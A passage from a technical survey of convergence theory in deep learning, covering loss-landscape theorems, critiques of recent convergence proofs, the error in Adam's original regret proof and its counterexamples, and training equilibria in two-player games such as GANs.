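Adding neurons or layers does not remove these regions. Petzka and Sminchisescu prove that such regions exist for some deep sigmoid networks that have a layer with at least as many neurons as training examples. This refuted a conjecture that all local minima of such networks are global. They conclude that a proof that gradient descent always reaches a global minimum in these networks cannot rely on the shape of the loss alone and must also use the starting point, the training procedure or the data. In practice the danger may be small, since the minima they construct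 are highly degenerate. Petzka and Sminchisescu expect that a proper initialization will rarely lead to one and that the noise in stochastic gradient descent will usually dislodge a run that gets stuck.

### What width guarantees

For deep networks, Li and colleagues prove a version of the 1991 claim that rules out only bad basins. Their theorem covers fully connected networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. The activation functions need only be continuous, but the loss must be convex in the network's output, and the inputs must differ from each other in at least one coordinate. Under these conditions, every basin contains a global minimum.

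The proof uses a matrix of the last hidden layer's outputs, with one row per neuron and one column for each of the N training examples. If the columns are linearly independent, which requires at least N neurons, some choice of output weights produces any desired outputs on the training set. With the earlier weights fixed, the loss is convex in the output weights, so it decreases along the straight line from the current output weights to the best ones. If the columns are not independent, a tiny change to the earlier weights makes them independent for many activation functions.

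The guarantee can fail with N − 1 hidden neurons. For any N distinct numbers as inputs, Li and colleagues find target outputs and a network of that width whose loss has a strict local minimum that is not global. Some practical networks are above the threshold of N. Li and colleagues mention the image networks VGG and Inception, whose widest layers have about 3 million and 1.3 million neurons, compared with about 1.2 million training images in the ImageNet competition data. The wide layer in those networks is not the last one, so a second theorem applies, which also requires that no later layer is wider than the one before it and that their activation functions never switch between increasing and decreasing.

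Training can fail even when there are no bad basins. The one-neuron network of Sun and colleagues, with loss (1 − vφ(w))², has as many neurons as examples, so the theorem covers it. But gradient descent started at w = −1 doesn't move, because the gradient there is zero. The flat region isn't a basin, since w can move to zero without raising the loss and then continue to where the loss is lower. Holzmüller's network, with 16 ReLU neurons and six training points, also meets the theorem's conditions, and its loss approached 1 instead of 0.

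### A local condition that uses nonnegativity

To show that descent reaches a global minimum, a proof has to follow the path from its starting point. Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, gives a condition that makes this possible without assuming the PL inequality everywhere. Let L be a nonnegative loss with continuous second derivatives. Take a ball of radius r around the starting point θ_0, and let α be the largest constant for which ‖∇L‖² ≥ α · L throughout the ball. The condition is

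4 · L(θ_0) < r² · α

If the condition holds, gradient flow stays in the ball and converges to a point where the loss is exactly zero, with the loss falling at least as fast as e^(−αt). Gradient descent with small enough steps does the same.

The proof bounds how far descent can travel, as in the argument for analytic losses. Inside the ball, the Łojasiewicz inequality holds with exponent 1/2 and constant √α, so the path's length is at most 2√(L(θ_0)/α). The condition makes this length less than r, so the path cannot leave the ball.

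Because the loss in this theorem is nonnegative, a point of zero loss must be a global minimum, even though the proof examines only one ball. If the loss could take negative values, reaching zero would not show that it had reached its minimum. The theorem also establishes that a point of zero loss exists, so we need not know this beforehand.

The condition is sufficient but much stricter than necessary. For the function f above, it holds only for starting points within about 0.18 of zero, while gradient descent with small steps succeeds from every starting point less than √2 from zero.

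To apply the condition to a network, Chatterjee uses the tangent kernel, a matrix with one row and one column for each of the n training examples. Each entry is the dot product of the gradients of the network's outputs on two examples, taken with respect to the parameters. For the average squared error, the ratio ‖∇L‖²/L is at least 4/n times the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix. If that eigenvalue is positive and the loss is not zero, some small change in the parameters reduces the loss.

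The theorem then guarantees convergence to zero training loss for networks of any fixed depth and width, under these premises:

- The inputs are linearly independent, so there are no more examples than numbers in each input.
- The activation functions are smooth and strictly increasing and equal zero at zero, like tanh.
- Training starts with zero biases and zero first-layer weights, positive weights in the other hidden layers, and output weights above a threshold that depends on the data and the network.

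The positive weights keep contributions from different paths through the network from cancelling. Chatterjee reports that this initialization can also speed up training considerably in experiments with narrow networks. The most restrictive assumption is that the training inputs are linearly independent. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so at most 3,072 images can be linearly independent, but the training set has 50,000. Chatterjee makes no claim about problems with many more examples than input dimensions, or about stochastic gradient descent.

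### A theorem that assumes convergence

Other proofs avoid restrictions on the data by making the network extremely wide. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) studies the mean-field limit, in which a single hidden layer has infinitely many neurons. In this limit, the network is a probability distribution over possible neurons, and training changes that distribution. The results cover common activation functions such as sigmoid, tanh and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), each under further technical assumptions. They also cover a single attention layer with infinitely many parallel heads. Attention layers are the components of language models that combine information from different words.

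If the distribution of neurons converges during training, its limit is a global minimizer, provided that the initial distribution spreads over the whole parameter space and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Suppose the limit were not a global minimizer. Petit and colleagues prove that the parameter space would then contain an "escape region", in which neurons keep moving outward. Because the initial distribution covers the whole space, some neurons would end up in this region, and their growing size would contradict the convergence.

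The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that the distribution converges in the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one distribution's mass must move to form the other. Convergence in this distance also requires the average squared size of the neurons to converge. The one-dimensional function f shows why this assumption matters. If descent on f converges, it converges to the global minimum, unless it starts exactly at a hilltop or lands on one. A run from x = 2 does not converge, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

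### A claim for almost all architectures

*Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (Jakhmola, 2025) makes the much broader claim that, for almost any architecture, gradient flow makes the squared training loss decay exponentially with probability one. The network needs at least as many parameters as the number of training examples times the number of outputs, and the starting parameters and the inputs must come from continuous distributions.

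The proof also uses the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel. If this eigenvalue is at least λ₀ from time 0 to T, the loss at any time t in that interval is at most e^(−2λ₀t) times its starting value. Jakhmola argues that the eigenvalue is always positive and therefore has a positive minimum λ₀ on the interval. But this minimum depends on T, and the proof doesn't rule out that it shrinks toward zero as T grows. For example, if the eigenvalue at time t were 1/(1+t)², it would always be positive, but the argument would guarantee only that the loss falls to e^(−2), or about 14 percent, of its starting value. Shrinking step sizes stalled the descent on x² for the same reason.

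The argument that the eigenvalue is positive is also incomplete. It shows that at any fixed time the probability of a zero eigenvalue is zero, but this does not rule out a zero eigenvalue at some time during training. Similarly, a ball thrown upward from a random height has zero probability of being at exactly two metres at a given moment, but it may well pass that height.

A more basic problem appears in a network with only two weights. Let the output be u·v·x, and let the two training examples be (1, 1) and (2, 0). The stated conditions allow the identity as an activation function, and there are two parameters for two examples with one output each. But the output is always a straight line through the origin, and no such line fits both points. The loss, defined in the paper as half the sum of squared errors, is therefore always at least 0.4 and can't decay to zero. Almost any other pair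 of examples also keeps the loss from reaching zero. The proof fails because it treats the determinant of the kernel as a polynomial that is nonzero almost everywhere, while for this network the determinant is zero for all weights and inputs.

In the paper's experiments, the training loss fell roughly exponentially for several larger networks. The experiments used 10,000 steps of size 0.00001, which corresponds to a total time of 0.1 under gradient flow, so they do not test how the smallest eigenvalue behaves in the long run.

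### Theorems that training misses the global minimum

*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025) proves that, for ReLU networks with random starting parameters, the probability that training reaches a global minimum of the training loss tends to zero as the networks grow. The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent, Adam and many related methods. Because it also applies to plain gradient descent, it is unrelated to the error in Adam's original convergence proof.

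The proof relies on inactive neurons. If a ReLU neuron's weighted input is negative for every possible input, the neuron always outputs zero. Small changes to its own weights then don't affect the loss, so the gradient with respect to those weights is zero. All the optimizers in the theorem leave those weights unchanged, and if the neuron is in the first hidden layer, it stays inactive forever.

Neurons that are inactive on every input are common at initialization. Suppose the input is one number between −1 and 1, and a neuron's weight and bias both come from a standard normal distribution. The neuron is inactive on the whole interval when the bias is below minus the absolute value of the weight, which has probability 1/4. In a layer of 16 such neurons, the chance that none is inactive on the whole interval is (3/4)^16, about 1 percent, and it falls exponentially as the layer widens.

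An inactive neuron matters only if it could have lowered the loss. Do and colleagues therefore assume that, with a probability that tends to one as the networks grow, the lowest possible training loss is greater than zero. Under this assumption, they show that putting inactive neurons to use can lower the loss of a network that has enough of them, so the network isn't at a global minimum. If the lowest loss is zero, the active neurons may reach it on their own, and the argument fails.

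This assumption keeps the theorem consistent with those that guarantee zero training loss. The theorem requires distinct inputs, and a large enough network can normally fit any finite set of distinct inputs exactly, so the dataset must generally grow with the networks for the lowest loss to stay positive. Chatterjee's theorem, by contrast, applies when an exact fit exists. It also uses strictly increasing activation functions, which never make a neuron inactive, and a specially chosen starting point instead of a random one. The theorem of Li and colleagues requires at least as many neurons as examples, which also makes an exact fit possible, and it does not describe where an optimizer ends up.

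The mean-field results are compatible for a different reason. A network of 10,000 neurons that starts with 100 inactive ones behaves like a network of 9,900, whose best possible loss may be only slightly higher. As the width increases, the trained loss could approach the minimum while the probability of reaching it exactly tends to zero.

In their abstract, Do and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as proof that training fails. They write that training may well succeed, but if it does, the explanation must be that the loss converges to a value close to the minimum but above it. The theorem does not estimate this gap, so it gives no reason to expect a poor network.

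*Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) proves a companion result about the expected loss instead of the training loss. For any fully connected architecture, there is a positive probability that the expected loss stays above its optimum throughout training. The result requires that the activation function be flat on some interval, as ReLU is, and that the best prediction depend on the input. The second condition is necessary, because earlier work proved that stochastic gradient descent reaches the optimum with probability one when the target is constant.

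The paper calls this a rather weak conclusion, since the theorem does not show how large the probability is, and it can be tiny. Training can fail, for example, if every neuron in a hidden layer starts inactive, because the output is then the same for all inputs. In the example with 16 neurons and one input, the probability of this is (1/4)^16, or about one in four billion. This failure becomes likely only in networks that are very deep for their width, because each additional layer adds another chance that all its neurons start inactive. If the layers also widen, the theorem requires the depth to grow faster than any exponential in the square of the width.

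Jakhmola extends the September 2025 theorem to ReLU networks, but if a whole layer starts inactive, the network's output stays constant across inputs, so its training loss cannot approach zero unless all the targets are equal. Even a small positive probability of this contradicts a claim that training succeeds with probability one.

### Benign landscapes with slow training

Training can be impractically slow even when the loss has no bad local minima. Petit and colleagues cite an earlier result for linear networks with one weight per layer. In these networks every local minimum is global, but gradient descent from a standard random start can take time that grows exponentially with the number of layers.

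*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) examines this in a model that can perform logical computations, the tree tensor network. Each node in the tree combines the outputs of the nodes below it using a function that is linear in each input separately, like multiplication. Such a network can represent any logical formula that uses each variable once, such as parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the input bits are 1.

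Furman and colleagues prove that for every target the network can represent exactly, every local minimum is global if its weights have the smallest norm of any weights that give the same function. Once this condition holds, gradient flow preserves it. They also prove that, even without this condition, a continuous path leads from every non-optimal point to a lower loss, and the loss never rises along the path. They checked the main theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

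These results apply even when the target is the parity of an unknown subset of n bits, which is hard to learn. The standard model of gradient descent in this field is a method that uses only noisy estimates of averages over the data. A theorem by Kearns implies that no such method can learn every parity in a number of steps polynomial in n. So for some parities, training takes too long even though no bad local minimum blocks it.

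The paper suggests that very flat saddles are responsible. Its example, for the parity of all n bits, is a point where every entry of every node is 1/2, which it describes as halfway to learning the function. This point is a saddle, and within a small distance d of it the loss can fall by at most a constant times d^(n/2 + 1), where the exponent is 33 for 64 bits.

A one-dimensional model illustrates the delay. If the loss near a saddle is −x^p/p, gradient flow follows dx/dt = x^(p−1). Going from x = 0.1 to x = 1 takes about 2.3 time units for an ordinary saddle (p = 2) and about 3 × 10²⁹ for p = 33.

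Furman and colleagues have not proved that such saddles cause the hardness. Their calculation covers only one parity and one point, not the whole class of parities in Kearns's theorem, and they do not show that training from a typical start passes near that point. Their theorems also use the expected loss instead of the loss on a sample, and they give examples in which bad local minima appear when the assumptions are relaxed.

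## Convergence of the optimizer: the Adam proof and its counterexamples

Most of the theorems so far concern gradient descent, but most large networks are trained with Adam or one of its variants. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) introduced the method with a proof that it converges on convex problems. The proof contained an error, and the theorem turned out to be false.

### How Adam updates a parameter

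For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient. If g_t is the gradient at step t, the averages are

m_t = β₁ · m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁) · g_t

v_t = β₂ · v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂) · g_t²

The decay parameters β₁ and β₂, which are unrelated to the smoothness constant β, are at least 0 and below 1. They set how quickly old gradients fade. With the recommended values of 0.9 and 0.999, m averages over roughly the last 10 steps and v over roughly the last 1,000. Both averages start at zero, which makes their early values too small, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁^t and 1 − β₂^t to get corrected averages m̂ and v̂. The update is

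θ_t = θ_(t−1) − α · m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

The step size α is 0.001 by default, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Multiplying the loss by 1,000 multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by 1,000, so the step stays practically the same. Gradient descent would hardly move a parameter with tiny gradients, but Adam still moves it by about α per step as long as its gradients keep the same sign. This helps when different layers of a network have gradients of very different sizes, but it also makes the counterexamples possible.

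### The claim about regret

Kingma and Ba worked in a setting called online convex optimization. At each step the learner chooses parameters θ_t and only then sees a convex loss f_t, which could be the loss on the next batch of data. The regret after T steps is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight:

R(T) = Σ f_t(θ_t) − min_θ Σ f_t(θ)

If the average regret R(T)/T tends to zero, the learner does as well in the long run as if it had used the best fixed parameters from the start. In ordinary training with randomly sampled batches and a convex loss, this also means that the expected loss at the average of all the parameters visited approaches the minimum.

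Kingma and Ba claimed that Adam's regret grows no faster than √T, so that its average regret tends to zero. They assumed bounded gradients, parameters that stay within a fixed distance of each other, and β₁²/√β₂ < 1. The step size had to shrink like α/√t, and β₁ by a factor λ < 1 at every step. They stated that the analysis does not apply to non-convex problems, which include training neural networks.

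Even a correct proof would have guaranteed little over any realistic number of steps. The last term of Kingma and Ba's bound contains the factor 1/(1 − λ)². They describe λ as typically close to 1, for example 1 − 10⁻⁸, which makes this factor 10¹⁶. With one parameter, the default settings, and gradients and distances of at most 1, the whole term is about 1.6 × 10¹⁸. Regret in this case cannot exceed 1 per step, so the bound gives no information until training has run for more than 10¹⁸ steps.

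### The step that fails

The error is easiest to see with a single parameter and β₁ = 0. Write η_t = α_t/√v_t for the effective step size, so that the update is θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η_t g_t. Squaring the distance to the best fixed choice θ* gives

(θ_(t+1) − θ*)² = (θ_t − θ*)² − 2η_t g_t(θ_t − θ*) + η_t² g_t²

Convexity ensures that f_t(θ_t) − f_t(θ*) is at most g_t(θ_t − θ*). Solving the equation for that product and adding up over all steps bounds the regret. With d_t = (θ_t − θ*)², the result is

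R(T) ≤ d_1/(2η_1) + ½ Σ d_t · (1/η_t − 1/η_(t−1)) + ½ Σ η_t g_t²

where the first sum starts at t = 2. The last sum grows no faster than √T. To handle the other sum, Kingma and Ba replaced each d_t by D², the largest value it can take. Neighbouring terms then cancel, and what remains is at most D²√v_T · √T/(2α), which also grows like √T.

This replacement is valid only where the bracket is nonnegative. Where the bracket is negative, a larger d_t makes the term smaller, so the result is no longer an upper bound. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, first presented in 2018, identified this as the main flaw. Written out, the bracket is

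√v_t/α_t − √v_(t−1)/α_(t−1)

For gradient descent, v is constant and α_t shrinks, so the bracket is positive. AdaGrad, an older method, divides by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients. That sum never falls, so the bracket can't be negative for AdaGrad either. In Adam, v falls whenever recent gradients are smaller than earlier ones.

A single zero gradient makes the bracket negative if any earlier gradient was nonzero. The zero gradient multiplies the corrected average v̂ by 1 − 1/(1 + β₂ + ... + β₂^(t−1)), which is smaller than 1 − 1/t, and the shrinking step size can offset this drop only if the factor is at least 1 − 1/t. Zero gradients are common in sparse data, such as word counts, where most words are missing from most texts. Kingma and Ba had singled out sparse data as the case where their bound was especially good.

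Reddi and colleagues also found problems in two supporting lemmas. One bounds Σ|g_t|/√t by 2G · √(Σg_t²), where G is the largest gradient. For the gradients 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, G is 1 and the bound fails from the 31st step. This error is easy to fix because a cruder bound still grows only like √T. The error involving the negative bracket cannot be fixed, because the theorem itself is false.

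### A counterexample with three slopes

Let x lie in the interval from −1 to 1, and let the losses repeat in the order 3x, −x, −x. Each cycle of losses adds up to x, so the best fixed choice is x = −1, with a total loss of −1 per cycle, and the worst is x = 1, with a total loss of 1.

With both decay parameters and ε set to zero, m̂ is the current gradient and √v̂ is its absolute value, so Adam moves x by exactly α_t against the sign of the slope. In each cycle, x moves one step left on the slope of 3 and two steps right on the two slopes of −1. The step sizes α/√t have an infinite sum, so x eventually reaches the right end of the interval, where projection keeps it from leaving. From then on, the total loss over each three-step cycle is about 2 higher than it would be at x = −1, so the average regret tends to 2/3.

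Gradient descent moves x left by 3α and then right by 2α, so x gradually reaches −1. The sum of the slopes determines this net direction, whereas the net direction of Adam without memory depends on which sign is more common among the slopes.

This example falls just outside the conditions of Kingma and Ba's theorem, because the ratio β₁²/√β₂ is undefined when β₂ is zero. Reddi and colleagues use β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²) for slopes C, −1, −1, which gives β₂ = 0.1 when C is 3. In units of the current step size, the moves in each cycle then settle to about 1.05 to the left, followed by 0.76 and 0.97 to the right. The average regret is again at least 2/3. These settings satisfy the theorem's conditions, and the projection rule keeps the parameters within the required distance, so the example refutes the theorem.

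Raising β₂ makes Adam average squared slopes over more steps, which changes the size of its moves. With β₁ = 0, the drift on these three slopes turns left once β₂ exceeds about 0.47, and Adam then reaches x = −1. To make Adam fail at higher β₂, Reddi and colleagues make the large slope rarer and larger. They prove that, for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, Adam fails if a slope of C occurs once every C steps, all other slopes are −1, and C is large enough. Their conditions on C are sufficient for failure and are met once C reaches about 490 for β₂ = 0.95 and about 43,000 for β₂ = 0.999. Each cycle of C steps adds 2 to the regret, so the average regret per step is 2/C.

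Smaller values can suffice. Reddi and colleagues ran a simulation with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, in which the slope was 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise. Adam ended at x = 1, and did so again when the large slope came at random with probability 0.01. They also prove that no fixed ε rules out such failures, since rescaling the losses makes any given ε negligible.

### AMSGrad

Reddi and colleagues proposed a small repair called AMSGrad. It replaces v_t in the denominator by the largest value that v has reached so far:

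v̂_t = max(v̂_(t−1), v_t)

In AMSGrad, v̂ is this maximum, not Adam's corrected average. The denominator never decreases, so the bracket in the proof is never negative. On the repeating slopes 3, −1, −1, with no memory besides the maximum, v̂ is 9 from the first step. In each cycle, AMSGrad moves x left by α_t, then right twice by about α_t/3 each time, so it reaches x = −1.

With this change the proof works, and regret grows no faster than √T. The proof still requires β₁ to shrink over time, although β₁/t is enough. In a footnote, Reddi and colleagues report that an earlier version of this proof left out a factor of 2/(1 − β₁). The factor changes the size of the bound but not how fast it grows with T.

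"On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond" also describes a fix that keeps Adam's update rule but increases β₂ over time as 1 − 1/t. Then v is the plain average of all squared gradients so far, and the method is close to AdaGrad with momentum.

### Failure for every fixed pair of decay parameters

The 2018 result did not cover settings with β₁ ≥ √β₂, and the losses in its counterexamples needed slopes that grew with the length of Adam's memory. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) removes both limits. For every fixed β₁ and β₂ and every ε, it gives a sequence of linear losses on [−1, 1], with slopes between 1 and 3 in absolute value, on which Adam's average regret does not tend to zero.

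Their slopes repeat as 2 + δ, −1, −1, where δ is a small positive number. The slopes do not depend on x, so neither do m and v. Each cycle multiplies m by β₁³ and adds a constant. The effect of m's starting value therefore shrinks, and m settles into three repeating values. v does the same.

Suppose first that δ is zero. The three values of m add up to zero, with one positive and two negative. But v is largest just after the big slope, so Adam divides the positive m by the largest denominator, and the moves don't cancel. For example, with both decay parameters at 1/2, m settles to 0.71, −0.14 and −0.57, while √v settles to 1.65, 1.36 and 1.20. In units of the step size, x moves 0.43 to the left, then 0.10 and 0.48 to the right.

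A small enough increase in δ does not reverse this drift, because the moves depend continuously on δ. It does make x = −1 the best fixed choice, because the slopes now add up to δ, which is positive. Heilman and Mohanty prove that x converges to 1 and that the average regret tends to 2δ/3, provided the step sizes shrink smoothly to zero and have an infinite sum, as with α/√t. The infinite sum lets x get all the way to 1, the worst point, whereas in the earlier descent on x² a finite sum left the parameter short of the minimum.

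The theorem's lower bound on the average regret depends on β₁ and β₂. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, by the formulas for m and v, x drifts in the wrong direction only if δ is below about 0.0027, so the average regret in this family stays below 0.002. With β₂ = 0.999, δ must be below about 0.00005. The drift is then so weak that, at a constant step size of 0.001, x would need more than 160 million steps to cross the interval.

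Heilman and Mohanty extend the result to the three slopes in random order and to several relatives of Adam, including AdamW and Muon. AdamW also shrinks the weights a little at every step. Its example uses the interval from −4 to −2, where shrinking x toward zero also pushes it in the wrong direction. Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, equalizes the strength of the averaged gradient in all directions. For a single number, it moves x by a fixed amount against the sign of m, so it takes one step left and two steps right, as in the simplest counterexample. The matrix version varies only one entry, so it doesn't test how Muon handles a full matrix.

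The example does not carry over directly to AMSGrad or AdaGrad, whose denominators do not rise and fall with each cycle. Heilman and Mohanty cite a later proof that AMSGrad's regret grows no faster than √T even with a constant β₁ below √β₂.

### Convergence once the problem is fixed

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They study a loss that is the average of n batch losses, as in ordinary training, and which need not be convex. Each batch loss must be smooth, and the average must have a lower bound. The batch gradients may vary, but the sum of their squared lengths can be at most D₁ times the squared length of the full gradient, plus a constant D₀.

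Under these assumptions, they report that Adam converges if β₁ < √β₂ and β₂ exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem. When D₀ is zero, Adam converges to stationary points. D₀ can be zero only if every batch gradient vanishes wherever the full gradient does, as can happen when a network fits all its data exactly. When D₀ is positive, Adam is only guaranteed to reach a neighbourhood of the stationary points, even with shrinking step sizes. The guarantee does not extend to global minima, which Adam usually fails to reach in large ReLU networks that cannot fit their data exactly.

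A large β₂ helps because v then changes slowly and stays close to its average over the batches. Adam therefore divides all the batch gradients by nearly the same number, which preserves their relative sizes. With more batches, v must average over more steps, so the threshold for β₂ rises with n and so falls as the batches get larger. When Adam works badly, Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest raising β₂ first, especially with small batches, and then trying values of β₁ below √β₂.

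The two sets of results are compatible because they choose the problem and the settings in a different order:

- Reddi and colleagues, and Heilman and Mohanty: for every choice of β₁ and β₂ (in the 2018 paper, with β₁ < √β₂), there is a problem on which Adam fails.
- Zhang and colleagues: for every problem of their kind, there is a threshold above which β₂ makes Adam converge.

The slopes 2 + δ, −1, −1 show how both results can hold. With δ = 1 and β₁ = 0, Adam reaches the right answer for any β₂ above about 0.47. But for any fixed β₂, Adam fails again if δ is small enough. Zhang and colleagues compare this with gradient descent, which is still widely used even though its step size also has to suit the problem. Every smooth loss has a step size that works, but no single step size works for all of them.

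The order Zhang and colleagues use, with the problem fixed before the settings, only partly matches practice. They argue that practitioners have a problem first and tune the settings afterwards, but they also note that 0.9 and 0.999 are the defaults in deep learning libraries, and anyone who uses those defaults without tuning has fixed the settings before the problem. Even someone who tunes usually can't calculate the threshold, because it depends on constants that are unknown for a real network. The theorem guarantees that a good β₂ exists, but finding out whether 0.999 is large enough for a given network takes an experiment.

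To test this, they trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On each dataset they tried 2,500 settings, varying β₁ and β₂ from 0 to 0.98 in steps of 0.02. When β₂ was large, the training error was small for almost every β₁. When both parameters were small, the error in one region was about 1.4 times as large. These results support the advice to use a large β₂, but also suggest that poor settings can have mild effects on real data. The grid does not reach the default β₂ of 0.999.

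### Objections to the divergence proof

Zhang and colleagues also claim that, for a fixed number of batches n, there is a region of small β₂ where some problem makes Adam diverge to infinity. They say this region grows to include every pair of settings as n increases. Heilman and Mohanty object to parts of this proof.

The example uses functions made of a linear piece and a quadratic piece, with an adjustable constant a. Heilman and Mohanty point out that the functions are discontinuous unless a = 1, and substituting x = −1 into the two pieces confirms this. The proof covers only a = 1 and a step size that stays constant within each pass through the data. It also requires a small step size, and one of its conditions seems to require β₁ < √(1 − β₂).

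The condition on β₁ matters most. For β₂ = 0.95 it would limit β₁ to about 0.22, well below the usual 0.9, and no increase in n would remove that limit. If Heilman and Mohanty are right, the proof does not show that the region grows to cover all settings. They think the problems can be fixed and suggest other functions, built from −x² and 16x², that should give the intended result. Their objections do not affect the proof that Adam converges for large β₂.

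### Common settings and the region of failure

According to Heilman and Mohanty, GPT-3's developers used Adam and DeepSeek-V3's developers used AdamW, both with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. Since β₁ is less than √β₂ (about 0.975), GPT-3's settings lie in the region where Reddi and colleagues proved that Adam can fail. Heilman and Mohanty's result also covers AdamW, yet both models trained successfully.

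A pair of settings being in that region is weak evidence of danger, because Heilman and Mohanty proved that the region contains every fixed pair. A more useful test is whether the gradients in a real training run resemble those in the counterexamples, where rare large gradients point against many small ones. Reddi and colleagues call their examples carefully constructed, but they think the same effect could realistically at least slow training down. They had seen reports of poor convergence in tasks where a few batches produced large, informative gradients.

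Gradient clipping, a common safeguard, would not help in such a case. GPT-3's developers also clipped gradients, scaling down any gradient whose length exceeded 1. Clipping turns the slopes 3, −1, −1 into 1, −1, −1, and even plain gradient descent then moves x to the wrong end.

Milder forms of the problem may be more common than outright failure. Heilman and Mohanty cite a theorem by Dereich and colleagues that, for random strongly convex quadratic losses, Adam converges to the true minimizer only if the data distribution is symmetric. Skewed data shift the point where Adam settles, and a small shift could go unnoticed.

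Adam worked in practice even though its convergence theorem was false. Kingma and Ba had tested the method on logistic regression and several neural networks, where it usually matched or beat the alternatives. Those experiments were the evidence that applied to neural networks, and they did not depend on the proof. Heilman and Mohanty count nearly 250,000 citations of the Adam paper as of July 2026.

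AMSGrad has the better guarantee, but Heilman and Mohanty observe that Adam still appears to be more widely used. Poor early results do not explain the difference, because in the first experiments by Reddi and colleagues, AMSGrad had lower training and test losses than Adam on MNIST with logistic regression and on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. One possible reason is that AMSGrad scales its steps using the largest v so far, which its proof relies on. Suppose v is about 1, β₂ is 0.999, and a single unusual batch produces a gradient of 100. Then v jumps to about 11, which makes the steps about 3.3 times smaller. In Adam the effect fades almost completely within 5,000 steps, but in AMSGrad the denominator stays at that level for the rest of the run.

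## Equilibria when two networks are trained against each other

The counterexamples to Adam involve one learner whose losses change from step to step. When two networks are trained against each other, every update to one changes the loss of the other.

In a zero-sum game, one learner's loss is the negative of the other's, so the two losses cannot both fall. The descent lemma still applies to each learner, but only while the other's parameters are fixed. When both learners update, no single quantity is guaranteed to fall at every step, so the argument that a decreasing loss must have a limit no longer applies.

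The goal of training two networks against each other is an equilibrium, a point where neither network can lower its own loss while the other stays fixed. A theorem may prove that an equilibrium exists, that training returns to it after a small disturbance (local stability), or that training reaches it from a realistic starting point.

### A game with two numbers

The simplest example is to minimize xy over x while maximizing it over y. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, since if either number is nonzero, the other learner can gain by moving. Suppose both learners take a gradient step of size h at the same time:

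x_new = x − h·y

y_new = y + h·x

Squaring and adding gives x_new² + y_new² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²). With h = 0.1, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1 percent per step, so the distance grows by a factor of 1.01^50, or about 1.64, in 100 steps and by a factor of about 145 in 1,000 steps. A smaller step slows the growth, but the distance grows at any nonzero step size. With infinitely small steps, the point circles the equilibrium at a constant distance.

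If the learners in the same game take turns instead, so that y responds to the new x, then x² − hxy + y² stays constant, and for h below 2 the point moves around an ellipse forever. The extragradient method first computes where an ordinary step would lead, then moves from the original point using the gradients found there. This multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − h² + h⁴, so 100 steps of size 0.1 shrink the distance to about 61 percent of its starting value. The equilibrium is the same under all three rules, but only the extragradient method converges to it.

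The Nash gap is the sum of what each learner could gain by switching to its best response. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. If x and y must stay between −1 and 1, the gap in this game is |x| + |y|. For networks, however, computing the gap means solving two further optimization problems, and ordinary gradient steps are not guaranteed to reduce it.

Games have a well-developed theory when the loss is convex for the minimizing learner and concave for the maximizing one. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), games between neural networks usually lack this structure, and alternating gradient steps can cycle or settle at points that need not be equilibria.

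### The 2014 theorem on generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator turns random noise into artificial samples, such as images, and the discriminator estimates the probability D(x) that a sample x is real. In the game that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the discriminator maximizes and the generator minimizes

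V = average of ln D(x) over real samples + average of ln(1 − D(x)) over generated samples

Their theorem first finds the best discriminator for a fixed generator. Let p_data and p_g be the probability densities of real and generated samples. At each x, the discriminator has to maximize p_data · ln D + p_g · ln(1 − D), and the maximum is at D = p_data/(p_data + p_g). Putting this back into V gives

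max over D of V = −ln 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_g)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two distributions differ. JSD is never negative, which is informative here because it equals zero only when the distributions are identical, so the generator does best exactly when it reproduces the data distribution. The theorem proves that the desired equilibrium exists, but it does not describe training.

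A second result in the paper does concern training. It proves that p_g converges to p_data under three premises:

- Both networks have unlimited capacity, so they can represent any function.
- The discriminator reaches its optimum before each update of the generator.
- Each update makes a small improvement to the distribution p_g itself, not to the generator's parameters.

The last premise lets the proof use convexity, because the maximum of V over D is convex in p_g but generally not in the generator's parameters. Real training meets none of the three premises. Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments took one discriminator step per generator step, since training the discriminator to its optimum each time would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset. They acknowledged that the proof's guarantee does not extend to networks and justified using them by their good performance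 in practice.

A value of V = −ln 4 during training is not a reliable sign of success, because a discriminator that outputs 1/2 for every sample gives this value whatever the generator produces. The value implies a perfect generator only if the discriminator is optimal.

### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the game to two parameters. In their "Dirac-GAN", every real sample is the number 0, the generator always outputs θ, and the discriminator gives a sample x the score ψx, with higher scores for samples it classes as generated. With the original GAN loss, the generator minimizes and the discriminator maximizes

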